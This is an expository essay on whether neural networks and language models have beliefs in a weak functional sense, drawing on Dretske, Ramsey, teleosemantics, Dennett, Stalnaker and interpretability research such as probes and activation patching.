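# Whether neural networks have beliefs in a weak, functional sense

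## What counts as a belief, and what a neural network is

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a present-day model continues with "Paris". People describe this as they would describe a person, saying that the model knows where the tower is or believes that it is in Paris. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true. They disagree partly about what happens inside the networks and partly about what counts as a belief.

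A model's writing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is little evidence that it believes this, since a guidebook can contain the same sentence and has no beliefs. In the weak sense, belief also requires something inside the model that represents the tower as being in Paris and guides what the model writes. Stronger definitions add requirements such as consciousness or the ability to reason from one's beliefs.

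### Propositions, credences and stored beliefs

People believe propositions, which are things that are true or false and that sentences can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", two sentences that express the same proposition. The distinction matters for language models because a model could have a habit that concerns only the words. If a model writes "Paris" after one English phrase about the Eiffel Tower's location, but answers wrongly when the question is in German or when a tourist asks which country's currency to bring to the tower, it has learned something about the phrase and perhaps nothing about the tower.

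Full belief is all or nothing, while a credence is a degree of belief between 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Philosophers often define credences in terms of bets. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to $0.75 for a ticket worth $1 if it is open, and so has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. Many people find it natural to say that full belief differs from high credence. Someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still treat the matter as open, yet fully believe that their son is at school with a lower credence.

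In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) relay a warning from the philosophers Keeling and Street against treating a language model's next-word probabilities as credences. The probabilities apply to pieces of text, and nobody has a reliable way to turn them into degrees of belief in a proposition. For example, after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a model could give some probability to "Light" or "love", since writers call Paris the city of both, and this would not indicate doubt about where the tower is.

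Philosophers also distinguish "occurrent" beliefs, which are active in a person's mind, from "dispositional" beliefs, which are stored. Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought rarely crosses his mind. His belief is occurrent when it does and dispositional the rest of the time.

### The weak reading

Let p be a proposition and s an internal state of some system. On the weak reading, the system believes p if three conditions hold.

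1. Information: s carries the information that p.
2. Use: the system uses that information, so that altering s would alter what the system does.
3. Fit: the behaviour that results suits p's being so.

The information condition needs some care. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, set out the main options. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, s carries the information that p only if, given suitable background conditions, the probability of p given s is 1. On a looser definition, s need only raise the probability:

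P(p | s) > P(p)

The strict definition, applied to every occasion, would make false belief impossible, because a state that guarantees p can never occur when p is false. The weak reading therefore needs the looser definition. But settled facts are a problem even for that one, because no state can raise a probability that is already 1, and the Eiffel Tower is in Paris whatever state a network is in. The solution is to compare many prompts that name different landmarks and check whether the state varies with the city, so that somebody who saw only the state could tell which city it was.

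A system can also carry information without using it. A tree's rings, for example, carry information about its age that the tree does not use. The use condition rules out such cases. The fit condition rules out accidental effects, such as when a state that carries the information about the tower affects the output only by making the sentences longer. What counts as suitable behaviour depends on the system's goal. A person who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella only if they would rather stay dry. For a language model, the obvious standard is its task, which is to continue a text plausibly or to give a user a correct answer.

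These conditions resemble ones already in the literature. *Representation in large language models* (2025) restates two criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activity inside the network must bear information about some feature, and the system must use that information to perform its task. Harding adds a criterion about misrepresentation, which the 2025 paper drops on the ground that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success within a narrow task. Millière and Buckner think some capacity for error is essential. Suppose flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain and bees occasionally do. If the state is about whatever triggers it, then it is about flies-or-bees and is never mistaken. They instead ask what the state has the function of detecting, where the function comes from evolution or, in a network, from training. The weak reading also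 has to allow for error, since false beliefs are beliefs. It can treat a state as being about whatever states of that type normally occur with, so that a single occurrence can be wrong.

Researchers use different criteria for belief in language models. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most recent studies look for what a model holds true. The paper itself counts anything that guides the model's response as a belief, whether or not the model holds it true. In the weak sense, a belief must both track how things are and help guide the model's response.

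It is still a low bar. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field and so lead them down, in the northern hemisphere, into water with less oxygen, which is where they thrive. That looks like information, use and fit. Dretske did not think such bacteria have full-fledged beliefs, though he regarded the question of exactly how much more it takes as one of terminology. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions on representation to some degree. Anyone who finds that absurd will want to add something, and philosophers have proposed a good many additions:

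- a role in reasoning, so that the state is available for drawing conclusions and making plans, and perhaps an inner structure whose parts can recombine into new thoughts (Jerry Fodor);
- integration with many other such states, acquired partly through learning (Dretske);
- a whole pattern of rational behaviour, including speech, that makes sense only if one credits the system with desires as well (Donald Davidson);
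- feelings and private episodes, such as surprise on finding that p is false, or a felt conviction that p is true;
- answerability to norms, so that a false belief is a defective one, and an ability to revise the belief when the evidence turns against it.

The word "weak" is also used in a debate about how much confidence belief needs. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue in *Belief is weak* that believing something takes no more than thinking it likely, and Clarke disputes this in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*. That question is independent of what sort of inner state belief needs.

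"Belief" is also a technical label in computer science. A belief network is a diagram whose nodes stand for propositions or variables and whose links carry conditional probabilities, and a deep belief network is a type of neural network. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, cite this usage to show that computer scientists already talk of beliefs in AI. But calling a structure a belief network is no evidence that it meets any of the conditions above, and Ma and Valton's argument does not rely on the name. They offer a broadly functional definition, on which a believer is disposed to reason and act in ways consistent with the proposition, and add that little in their argument would change if they used the term "belief-like states" instead.

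### How a neural network works

The basic part of a network is a unit, which takes in some numbers and puts out one. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that the network learns along with the weights. Many units side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights stay the same whatever text the network is processing, but the units' outputs, called activations, are computed anew for each input and discarded afterward.

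Training sets the weights. Engineers start with weights that are more or less random, feed in an example, and measure how bad the network's answer is with a number called the loss. For a language model the example is a stretch of existing text with the continuation hidden. Take the opening of *Anna Karenina*, up to "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own". If the network gives the true next word, "way", a probability of 0.2, the standard loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6; at a probability of 0.5 it would be about 0.7. An algorithm then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and shifts the weight a little in that direction:

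new w = old w − η · (∂loss/∂w)

The factor η is a small number that limits the size of each correction. Repeated over trillions of words, these corrections produce a network that predicts text very well. Nobody enters the location of the Eiffel Tower, so if the weights come to reflect it, they do so because that improved the predictions. Companies then train the model further on sample conversations and on human ratings of its answers, which turns it from a text-completer into a chatbot.

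Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token becomes a vector, meaning a long list of numbers, and the vector passes up through a stack of layers that keep revising it. A layer does two things to it. A mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "Tower" can come to reflect that the word before it was "Eiffel". Then a block of ordinary units, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

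P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next one. In each run, a plain language model uses only its weights and the text so far.

### Stored in the weights, active in the activations

A network's lasting weights and passing activations resemble Harry's standing opinion of plaid ties and the moments when he thinks of it. Goldstein and Levinstein propose that stored representations lie in the weights, and active ones occur in the activations as the network responds to a prompt. On this view, a model could have a stored belief about the Eiffel Tower even when it is not running, and would have an active one while processing the tower's name.

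Some evidence supports this picture. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe MLP blocks as recalling information. When the vector arriving at a block strongly signals a particular person or place, the block's weights add associated facts to it. If that is right, changing the weights should change the fact the model recalls. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced which internal states mattered most when a model recalled a fact, then rewrote the MLP weights that produce those states. The rewriting worked best in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Retraining GPT-J on the new fact also made the model give it every time, but the model then got nearly 90% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong.

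A fact stored in a network's weights can be spread across several layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, gave two models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and looked for the layers that the name has to pass through before the model can answer "German". They let a few chosen layers process Merkel's name and fed the layers in between with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the answer stayed "German", the model could do without the skipped layers. For most facts, the model needed several layers, often not adjacent ones, and for most there was at least one other set of layers that would also work. So if a network has stored beliefs, each is more like a disposition, spread over many weights, to produce a certain active state than like a sentence written down in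 one place.

The mapping also leaves out what a model learns from its prompt. If a user tells a chatbot that a film studio has built a copy of the tower in Rome, its later answers can reflect this for as long as the text remains in the prompt, even though its weights haven't changed. For this reason, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model might have active beliefs that respond to evidence, while the information in its weights stays frozen and may not count as belief.

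### Probes and interventions

A probe tests the information condition. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model registers that a sentence's subject is plural, as in "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb should be "are" even though the noun just before it is singular. They run the model on many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural and record the activations at one layer. They then train a small separate model, the probe, to tell the two groups apart from those activations alone. The usual probe is very simple. It multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results, and classifies the subject as plural if the total passes a threshold. If the probe also does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations carry the information. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. A powerful enough probe may even compute the answer by combining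 information in the activations that the model never combines.

To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers can intervene by changing the activations in the middle of a run and seeing whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. After "I ate these", a model should rank "apples" as more likely than "apple". If editing the supposed marker of plurality from plural to singular reverses that order, the model was relying on the marker. Researchers can also replace an activation with one from another run, which they call patching. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) do this with the Eiffel Tower prompt in *PatchLens*, a paper on a teaching tool. They run Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the prompt and copy the activation at the word "Tower" in layer 20. A rough readout, which converts that activation directly into vocabulary, ranks "France" first and "Paris"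 third. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it would normally complete with "Rome". When they replace the activation at the last piece of "Colosseum" with the copied one, the model writes "Paris" instead.

This result bears on fit as well as use, because the new output is the one that would suit the tower's location. But as Lincroft and colleagues point out, a single patch on one pair of prompts does not establish that the information is only at that spot, or that the same spot would matter for other landmarks. To test this, researchers repeat the patch across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts. A patch that changes nothing is even harder to interpret, because the model may have used the information at that spot but also had another way to reach the same answer, such as the spare routes that Hochman and colleagues found.

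## The view that a belief is an information-bearing state that guides behaviour

### Ramsey's map

The weak reading draws on a 1929 paper, *General Propositions and Causality*, in which the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". A map represents an area as being a certain way, so it can be accurate or inaccurate, and a traveller uses it to decide where to go. Ramsey took the idea that beliefs guide our actions from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019). But Ramsey did not hold the weak reading himself. The essay *The Next Swan* explains that he was describing beliefs that people hold consciously and express in words or images, which he distinguished from mere habits, such as an animal's avoiding food it has learned is harmful. On the weak reading, a state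 that represents the world and guides behaviour can be a belief even if it is not conscious or expressed in words or images.

A belief, like a map, does not move anybody by itself. The belief that it is raining does not make someone take an umbrella if they are happy to get wet. In *Materialism, Then and Now* (2020), Peter Godfrey-Smith credits Ramsey with seeing clearly how wants and beliefs combine to produce action. Godfrey-Smith treats this as the core of the mind, whereas the philosopher David Armstrong put perception and the will at the centre.

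General beliefs troubled Ramsey because the belief that all wasps can sting covers an unlimited number of wasps, and nobody can steer by an infinite map. He concluded that such a belief is a rule for judging: if I meet a wasp, I shall regard it as able to sting. Armstrong took up the map in the 1970s and treated a general belief as a disposition to extend it, much as brittleness is a disposition to break. Similarly, a neural network's activations are like the map, since they can represent the particular case it is processing, while its weights are like the rules that fill the map in.

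The comparison with maps also suggests that beliefs need not be sentences in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief points out that moving a mountain northward on a map changes its distance from every other landmark at once. Someone who kept a list of sentences would have to work out each new distance. But people can hold inconsistent beliefs, and it is hard to see how a single map could put the same mountain in two places.

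### What it takes to carry information

A printed map represents a lake because mapmakers use blue ink for water. Nobody has laid down what the states of a brain or a network stand for, so something else has to connect them with the world. Fred Dretske's answer begins with information. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of his 1981 book, gives the strict definition in full, where r is a signal, s is the thing it is about, F is some property, and k is what the receiver already knows:

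r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of petrol given the gauge's reading is 1. The connection must also be lawful. If two rooms both happen to be at 72°F, a thermometer in one carries no information about the other, because it would read the same even if the other room were colder.

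A probability of 1 looks unattainable, since a gauge's needle can always stick. Dretske replies that we assess an instrument while treating some background conditions as fixed, such as the stiffness of its spring. He admits that the choice of conditions is partly pragmatic, but thinks the same is true of our ordinary judgments about what people know.

He has three reasons for rejecting a lower threshold, such as 0.9. A signal could then carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with probability 0.91, without carrying the information that s is both, which might have a probability of only 0.83. Information would also get lost in copying, because each link in a chain could meet the threshold while the whole chain fell below it. Finally, someone could have the information that something is true without being in a position to know it. A person who draws a ball unseen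 from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, even though the probability that it is red is 0.94.

This last reason has little force against the weak reading, because that reading is about belief, and people can believe things they do not know. The weak reading uses the looser, probability-raising definition, for which Goldstein and Levinstein cite Marius Usher.

Consider a delivery robot that uses a neural network to find its way around an office building. One of the network's hidden units, meaning units that pass their output only to other units, is active at 95% of blocked doors and at 5% of open ones. Doors are blocked 20% of the time. In a thousand encounters with doors, the expected numbers are:

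| | Unit active | Unit inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door blocked | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Door open | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

When the unit is active, the probability that the door is blocked is 190/230, or about 0.83, up from 0.20. When it is inactive, the probability falls to 10/770, or about 0.01. On the looser definition, the active unit therefore carries the information that the door is blocked. On Dretske's definition, it does so only if some background condition rules out the false alarms. For example, if all forty came from low sun shining into the camera, the probability would be 1 with normal lighting treated as fixed.

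The looser definition is easy to satisfy. If the robot moves to a building where only 1% of doors are blocked, an active unit raises the probability that a door is blocked from 0.01 to about 0.16. By this definition, the unit still carries the information that the door is blocked, although the door is open five times out of six when the unit is active.

In the looser sense, a state can also carry information that one fact holds, and that fact can carry information that a second holds, without the state carrying information that the second holds. Suppose that the ten blocked doors the unit misses are the only doors with boxes piled in front of them. An active unit makes it more likely that the door is blocked, and a blocked door makes boxes more likely (0.05 instead of 0.01). Yet there are never boxes when the unit is active. This is compatible with the weak reading, because a robot could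 have a belief about whether a door is blocked without having one about boxes. But a researcher who has shown that a state tracks one fact cannot assume that it tracks other facts correlated with it.

The robot's camera image also carries information about the door, as well as the carpet and the lighting, but it would be odd to call the image a belief. Dretske's explanation is that belief begins when a system extracts one piece of information and discards the rest. Someone who glances around a room of 28 people may see all 28 without believing that there are 28, because they did not count. A program for recognising the letter A has to ignore the letter's size and slant, and the hidden unit does something similar if it responds to blocked doors whatever the angle, colour or light.

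### How information comes to control behaviour

The unit may still have no effect on the robot's behaviour. The robot might also have a laser that measures distance, and turn away from blocked doors because of the laser alone. An engineer can test this by switching the unit on and off. If the robot drives up to a blocked door when the unit is off, and reroutes at an open door when it is on, the robot was using the unit.

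In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske added a requirement about how the state came to have this control. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains it through a distinction between two sorts of cause. The triggering cause of the robot's turn is the blocked door ahead, which sets off the unit. The structuring cause is whatever happened earlier to connect the unit to the steering, and not, say, to the horn. Dretske's account of belief is about structuring causes, and it has three steps:

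1. Indication: an internal state C indicates that some condition F holds.
2. Recruitment: through learning, C comes to cause a movement M, and it does so because C indicates F.
3. Function: C now has the function of indicating F, and so represents F.

The philosopher Stephen Stich illustrates these steps with a rat in a box where pressing a bar produces food only when a light is on. The rat already has a perceptual state that indicates the light, but at first this state is not connected to pressing the bar. Conditioning connects them because pressing is rewarded when the light is on. The state then has the function of indicating the light, and on Dretske's view it is a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

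In a neural network, recruitment is a matter of arithmetic. Let u be 1 when the robot's unit is active and 0 when it isn't, and let w be the weight from the unit to an output that gives the probability q of rerouting. Let y be 1 if the door is in fact blocked and 0 if it is open. With the standard loss and the usual S-shaped function at the output, the slope that training follows is

∂loss/∂w = (q − y) · u

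Suppose w starts at zero and the network has learned only that a fifth of doors are blocked, so that q is 0.2 everywhere. The 190 blocked doors where the unit is active contribute 190 × (0.2 − 1) = −152, and the 40 open ones contribute 40 × 0.2 = 8. The total is −144, or −0.144 per door. Training moves a weight against the slope, so w increases and the unit gains influence over the steering. More generally, the average slope at this starting point is

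−P(active) · [P(blocked | active) − P(blocked)]

The term in square brackets is how much an active unit raises the probability that the door is blocked. If the unit were active equally often at blocked and open doors, this term would be zero and the weight would not change. So the unit comes to control the steering because it carries information, in the looser sense. Real training also changes the weights leading into the unit, so it builds the indicator while connecting it to the steering. That fits Dretske's description of children, who develop an inner structure that responds to birds as they learn what a bird is.

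Ludwig objects that beliefs have no fixed effect on behaviour. If I believe you have insulted me, I may insult you back, plot against you or do nothing, depending on my temper and what else I believe. Dretske's account explains why C causes the movement it was recruited to cause, but not why the same belief leads to different behaviour on another occasion. Dretske could say that learning recruits C for a flexible role in combination with other states, but Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could produce such a role.

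Training can produce a unit whose effect on behaviour depends on the current goal, at least on a small scale. Suppose the robot has two jobs, delivering parcels and clearing obstructions, and its network receives the current job as an input. Training on both jobs adjusts all the weights together, and could produce a unit that makes the robot avoid blocked doors when delivering parcels and approach them when clearing obstructions. Such a unit would also be a better candidate for a belief. If the robot only makes deliveries, it is hard to say whether the unit means "the door is blocked" or "turn round", because the robot always turns round when the door is blocked. The robot with two jobs sometimes approaches a blocked door instead, so the two meanings can be distinguished.

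### How the robot can be wrong

Now suppose the unit is active at an open door, and the robot takes a long detour. We would naturally say that the robot misrepresented the door as blocked. But the strict definition of information seems to rule out false beliefs. Dretske keeps the definition anyway, remarking that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

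Dretske replies by distinguishing a type of state from its particular occurrences. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use ink of that type to carry information about water, and a blue patch still means water when a careless mapmaker prints it over a desert. Similarly, a child who has learned what birds are may see an aeroplane and say "bird". The aeroplane has triggered a state of a type that developed to carry information about birds, so the child has a false belief. The robot's unit can be wrong in the same way, since its content comes from the type of state and not from the door in front of the robot. If a wheel slips and the robot veers away from an open door while the unit is inactive, the robot has malfunctioned but not misrepresented anything.

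Critics doubt that this reply works. If low sun on an open door sets off the unit now, it would have done so during training too. So perhaps the unit never indicated blocked doors, only doors that are either blocked or open in low sun, in which case it is right every time. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, concludes that bringing in learning does not give Dretske the possibility of misrepresentation he needs. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also argues that Dretske's attempt to get representation by combining correlation with function fails, though he thinks the failure points toward a better theory.

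The robot's training suggests a reply. The blocked doors contributed −152 to the slope and the open ones contributed 8, so the false alarms at sunlit doors worked against the connection between the unit and the steering. The unit controls the steering because of what happened at the blocked doors. If its function depends on what explains its control, its function is to indicate blocked doors, and it fails to do so correctly at the sunlit ones. This reply requires only that the correlation was good enough for training to exploit, so it fits the looser definition of information better than Dretske's own.

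### A blocked door or a dark rectangle?

Saying exactly what the state represents is a harder problem. If every blocked door the robot met in training was shut and made of dark wood, the unit might represent a blocked door or a dark rectangle.

In a similar case, Dretske asked why a child's concept of water is not a concept of oxygen, since everything the child learns to call water contains oxygen atoms. His answer is to test the child on things that contain oxygen but aren't water, such as rust. The child won't call rust water, which shows that the child was not responding to the oxygen. An engineer could likewise show the robot a black poster on a wall and a shut door painted white. If the unit is active for the white door and not for the poster, it isn't simply responding to dark rectangles.

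But suppose it is active for the poster and not for the white door. Then Dretske's test favours "dark rectangle", and the robot is ill-equipped for its job but has made no error about the poster, which is a dark rectangle. The same puzzle arises for toads, which snap at small, dark, moving things because these are usually flies. Karen Neander holds that a toad's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, while others hold that it represents a fly or food.

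Teleosemantics is a family of attempts to settle such questions by appeal to functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most supporters of teleosemantic theories identify a thing's function with the effect for which selection favoured things of that type. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if disease stops it from doing so. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to indicate it, so these theories allow for error.

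David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies the idea to monkeys that respond to one alarm call by running up into trees, to another by looking up and to a third by looking down. On this analysis, the behaviour of the monkeys that *hear* a call determines its content. The first call is true when there is a leopard, because that is when running up into a tree helps a monkey survive. In the robot, the part of the network that steers corresponds to the monkeys that hear the call. Rerouting helps the robot only if the door is blocked, so the unit represents a blocked door, and the robot is wrong about the poster.

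Neander looks instead at what the perceptual system has the function of responding to, which makes the content the dark rectangle again. Teleosemantics therefore doesn't settle the question by itself. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists this indeterminacy among the objections that thirty years of work have not satisfactorily answered. It proposes its own solution, but says the problem has done much to convince people that the whole approach may be doomed.

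In one respect, the content of a state is easier to determine in a trained network than in a toad, because engineers can look up what the training rewarded. If the loss depended on whether the door was blocked, a detour around a poster would have counted as a mistake, which favours "blocked door" as the content. Some uncertainty remains, because the loss actually depended on records of which doors were blocked, and those records may have contained errors. If somebody had marked every glass door as blocked, for example, "blocked or glass" would fit the training better. The choice between these contents sometimes affects whether the robot made a mistake on a particular occasion, but not whether it has a state that carries information and guides its steering.

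### Does training count as selection?

Natural selection works on random variation. Animals that happen to have a useful trait leave more offspring. Training instead calculates which way to move each weight. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge this difference but think it is irrelevant, because both processes make clear what counts as success and therefore what counts as working normally.

A further difference is that training a single network involves no population of rivals, but some teleosemantic theories do not require one. The functions in Dretske's theory come from conditioning within one animal's lifetime, and Justin Garson has proposed that selection can consist in keeping some things and losing others, without any copying. Under Larry Wright's still broader definition, the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it results in Z. The connection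 between the robot's unit and its steering meets this definition, since it makes the robot avoid blocked doors and exists because it does so.

Wright's original definition is too broad. It implies that if a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip has the function of letting the current through him. Wright later required the result to be beneficial in some way. For networks, lowering the loss is the obvious counterpart of a benefit.

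Language models raise a special difficulty because their initial training rewards them only for predicting text, so their states may have functions to do with words and none to do with towers or cities. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. For instance, some grasp of physics makes it easier to predict the next word in a physics textbook. Biology supports this answer. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, yet the heart has the function of pumping blood, because pumping blood helped organisms survive and reproduce. Similarly, a state could have the function of tracking which city a landmark is in because tracking this helped the model predict text. The argument is weaker where people often write things that are false, since training would then favour a state that tracks what people write.

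Teleosemantics also makes belief depend on the past. Two systems could be physically identical and differ in what they represent, or in whether they represent anything. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the robot's weights, the resulting robot would steer just as well, but its unit would have no function and so no content. (An ordinary copy of the trained network is different, since its weights come from the original's training.) Ludwig finds this dependence on the past implausible for people. Even if we were convinced that someone had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still explain their actions by their beliefs and desires.

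The weak reading avoids the problem because it doesn't require a particular history. The accidental robot believes that a door is blocked if its unit carries that information and steers the robot accordingly. But this means that nobody can use a training record to settle what the unit represents. One has to infer it from what normally accompanies the unit's activity, which makes it harder to choose between "blocked door" and "dark rectangle".

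### Goldstein and Levinstein's five conditions

Some philosophers think that representation takes more than carrying information and having effects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote three requirements from Jerry Fodor for a theory that posits beliefs and desires. The states it describes must be capable of being true or false, or something similar; they must have causal powers; and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. Goldstein and Levinstein draw on Fodor and on several rival theories to arrive at five conditions:

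1. Information: the system has internal states that carry information about the world.
2. Causal efficacy: these states help to produce its behaviour.
3. Reasoning: they do so in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
4. Structure: the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things they represent.
5. Selection: the states came to carry the information through evolution or a similar process.

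The delivery robot meets the information condition. It also meets the causal condition if it uses the unit, and the selection condition if training made the connection. It does badly on structure and reasoning, because a unit that is only on or off has almost no structure and the robot draws no conclusions from a door's being blocked. It could still have a belief on the weak reading, which requires neither. Ma and Valton are similarly permissive, and count a self-driving car's recognition of an obstacle as a perceptual belief.

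Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions. For information and causal efficacy, they rely on probes and interventions, including those on Othello-GPT, a small network trained on the moves of a board game. For structure, they cite an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020, examples that matched names for reds with the numbers computers use to specify colours. The model could then match names for blues with their numbers, which suggests it had learned how the colours relate to one another.

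Goldstein and Levinstein draw part of their evidence about reasoning from Sam Musker and Pavlick, who gave GPT-4 short stories about objects such as a bundle of cloth on a stick and asked whether each object was, for example, a mop. Like people, the model gave more weight to an object's physical structure and how somebody used it than to what its maker had intended. This evidence is weaker because it comes only from the model's answers, and Musker and Pavlick themselves hesitated to conclude that the model reasons about causes. Goldstein and Levinstein also grant that some experiments have had contrary results, but they think the overall case for representation in language models is strong.

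Goldstein and Levinstein reach no such verdict on belief, because nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, seem to act on a view of the world. They break a task into parts, test their work and change the plan when it fails. But their goals come from a user's instructions, and small changes in wording can alter what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They expect the question to be easier for those who think belief depends on internal representations, since researchers can inspect everything inside a network. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have also proposed four criteria for when a model's internal states count as beliefs.

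On the weak reading, writing one word instead of another is already behaviour, whether or not the model has plans or desires, so the open question about action is less pressing. Anyone who agrees with Ramsey that beliefs produce action only together with desires will also want evidence that the model has goals.

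## The view that a belief is a pattern in behaviour

People usually know what their friends believe from what those friends say and do, without knowing anything about their brains. Some philosophers conclude that a belief is a pattern in behaviour rather than a particular inner state. On their view, the delivery robot believes that a door is blocked if it acts, over a wide enough range of situations, as something with that belief would act. No single part of its network has to stand for the blocked door. The network's history doesn't matter either, whereas Dretske required learning to have given the state its role. This is also a weak reading of belief, since it does not require consciousness or reflection.

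### The intentional stance

Suppose someone is playing chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways of doing this:

- Physical stance: the player works out what the electric currents in the machine will do. This would succeed in principle, but the calculation would be hopelessly long. People mostly take this stance toward breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer will not respond because nobody has plugged it in.
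- Design stance: the player follows the instructions in the program and assumes that every part does its job. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for this, including for the people who had designed them.
- Intentional stance: the player asks which move would be most rational, given the goal of winning, the rules of chess and the information the computer has about the position.

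A player who takes the intentional stance toward a chess computer treats its information as beliefs and its goals as desires. Dennett thinks this is a small step, because the computer uses its information to choose moves, whereas someone who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English can't use the information in it.

Such predictions depend on what a system believes, which may differ from the facts. Dennett imagines training a man to press the button under the longer of two pictures, then showing him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer than it is. The man will press the button under the line that looks longer. To predict this, we need to know what he believes about the lines, because we would make the wrong prediction if we relied on their real lengths.

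The intentional stance also assumes that the system is rational. If a mouse can see a cat at the left-hand hole and cheese at the right-hand one, we predict that it will go right because we assume it draws the obvious conclusion from what it sees. No real system is perfectly rational, and as its lapses accumulate, the predictions become more awkward to make, until we have to go back to studying the system's design. Dennett adds that a believer's beliefs must be mostly true. We work out what a creature believes partly from what is around it, so if nearly all its "beliefs" were false, we would have no grounds for attributing any to it.

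In 1971, Dennett left open whether a chess computer really has beliefs. He claimed only that we can explain and predict its moves by attributing beliefs to it, and pointed out that the predictions would be the same if we spoke of "belief-analogues" instead. He later held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer. This position is a form of interpretationism.

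### Belief and desire as a pair

Robert Stalnaker, in his 1984 book *Inquiry*, defined belief and desire in terms of each other:

- A person desires p if they are inclined to do things that would usually lead to p, provided that their beliefs are correct.
- A person believes p if they are inclined to do things that would usually get them what they want, provided that p is true and their other beliefs are correct.

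Because belief and desire are each defined in terms of the other, we cannot settle what someone believes before working out what they want. We have to find a combination of beliefs and desires that fits everything they do, and more than one may fit. Suppose a man shelters under a tree whenever his credence that it will rain, multiplied by how much he would mind getting wet, is greater than the bother of walking there, which is 3. A credence of 0.8 and a dislike of 5 give 4, and so do a credence of 0.2 and a dislike of 20. He walks to the tree in both cases, so we cannot tell from the walk whether he thinks rain is likely.

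The same problem arises with a chatbot that agrees when a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It may believe this, or it may have the goal of pleasing the user. If it tells everyone else that the capital is Canberra, the second explanation is better. Observing more behaviour often helps to decide between such explanations, but Stalnaker did not think that dispositions to act were enough for belief. He added that beliefs must depend on the facts, so that in favourable conditions a person believes p because p is so. This requirement is close to the information condition.

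### Superficialism and belief*

Eric Schwitzgebel calls the broader family of views "superficialism". *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* defines it as the view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts at the surface, such as how they act and would act. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain no doubt explains why she seeks out company, but being an extravert consists in having such tendencies, so anyone with the same tendencies would be just as extraverted whatever their brain was like. Likewise, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so if asked, to avoid buying them and to think less of a friend's taste for wearing them.

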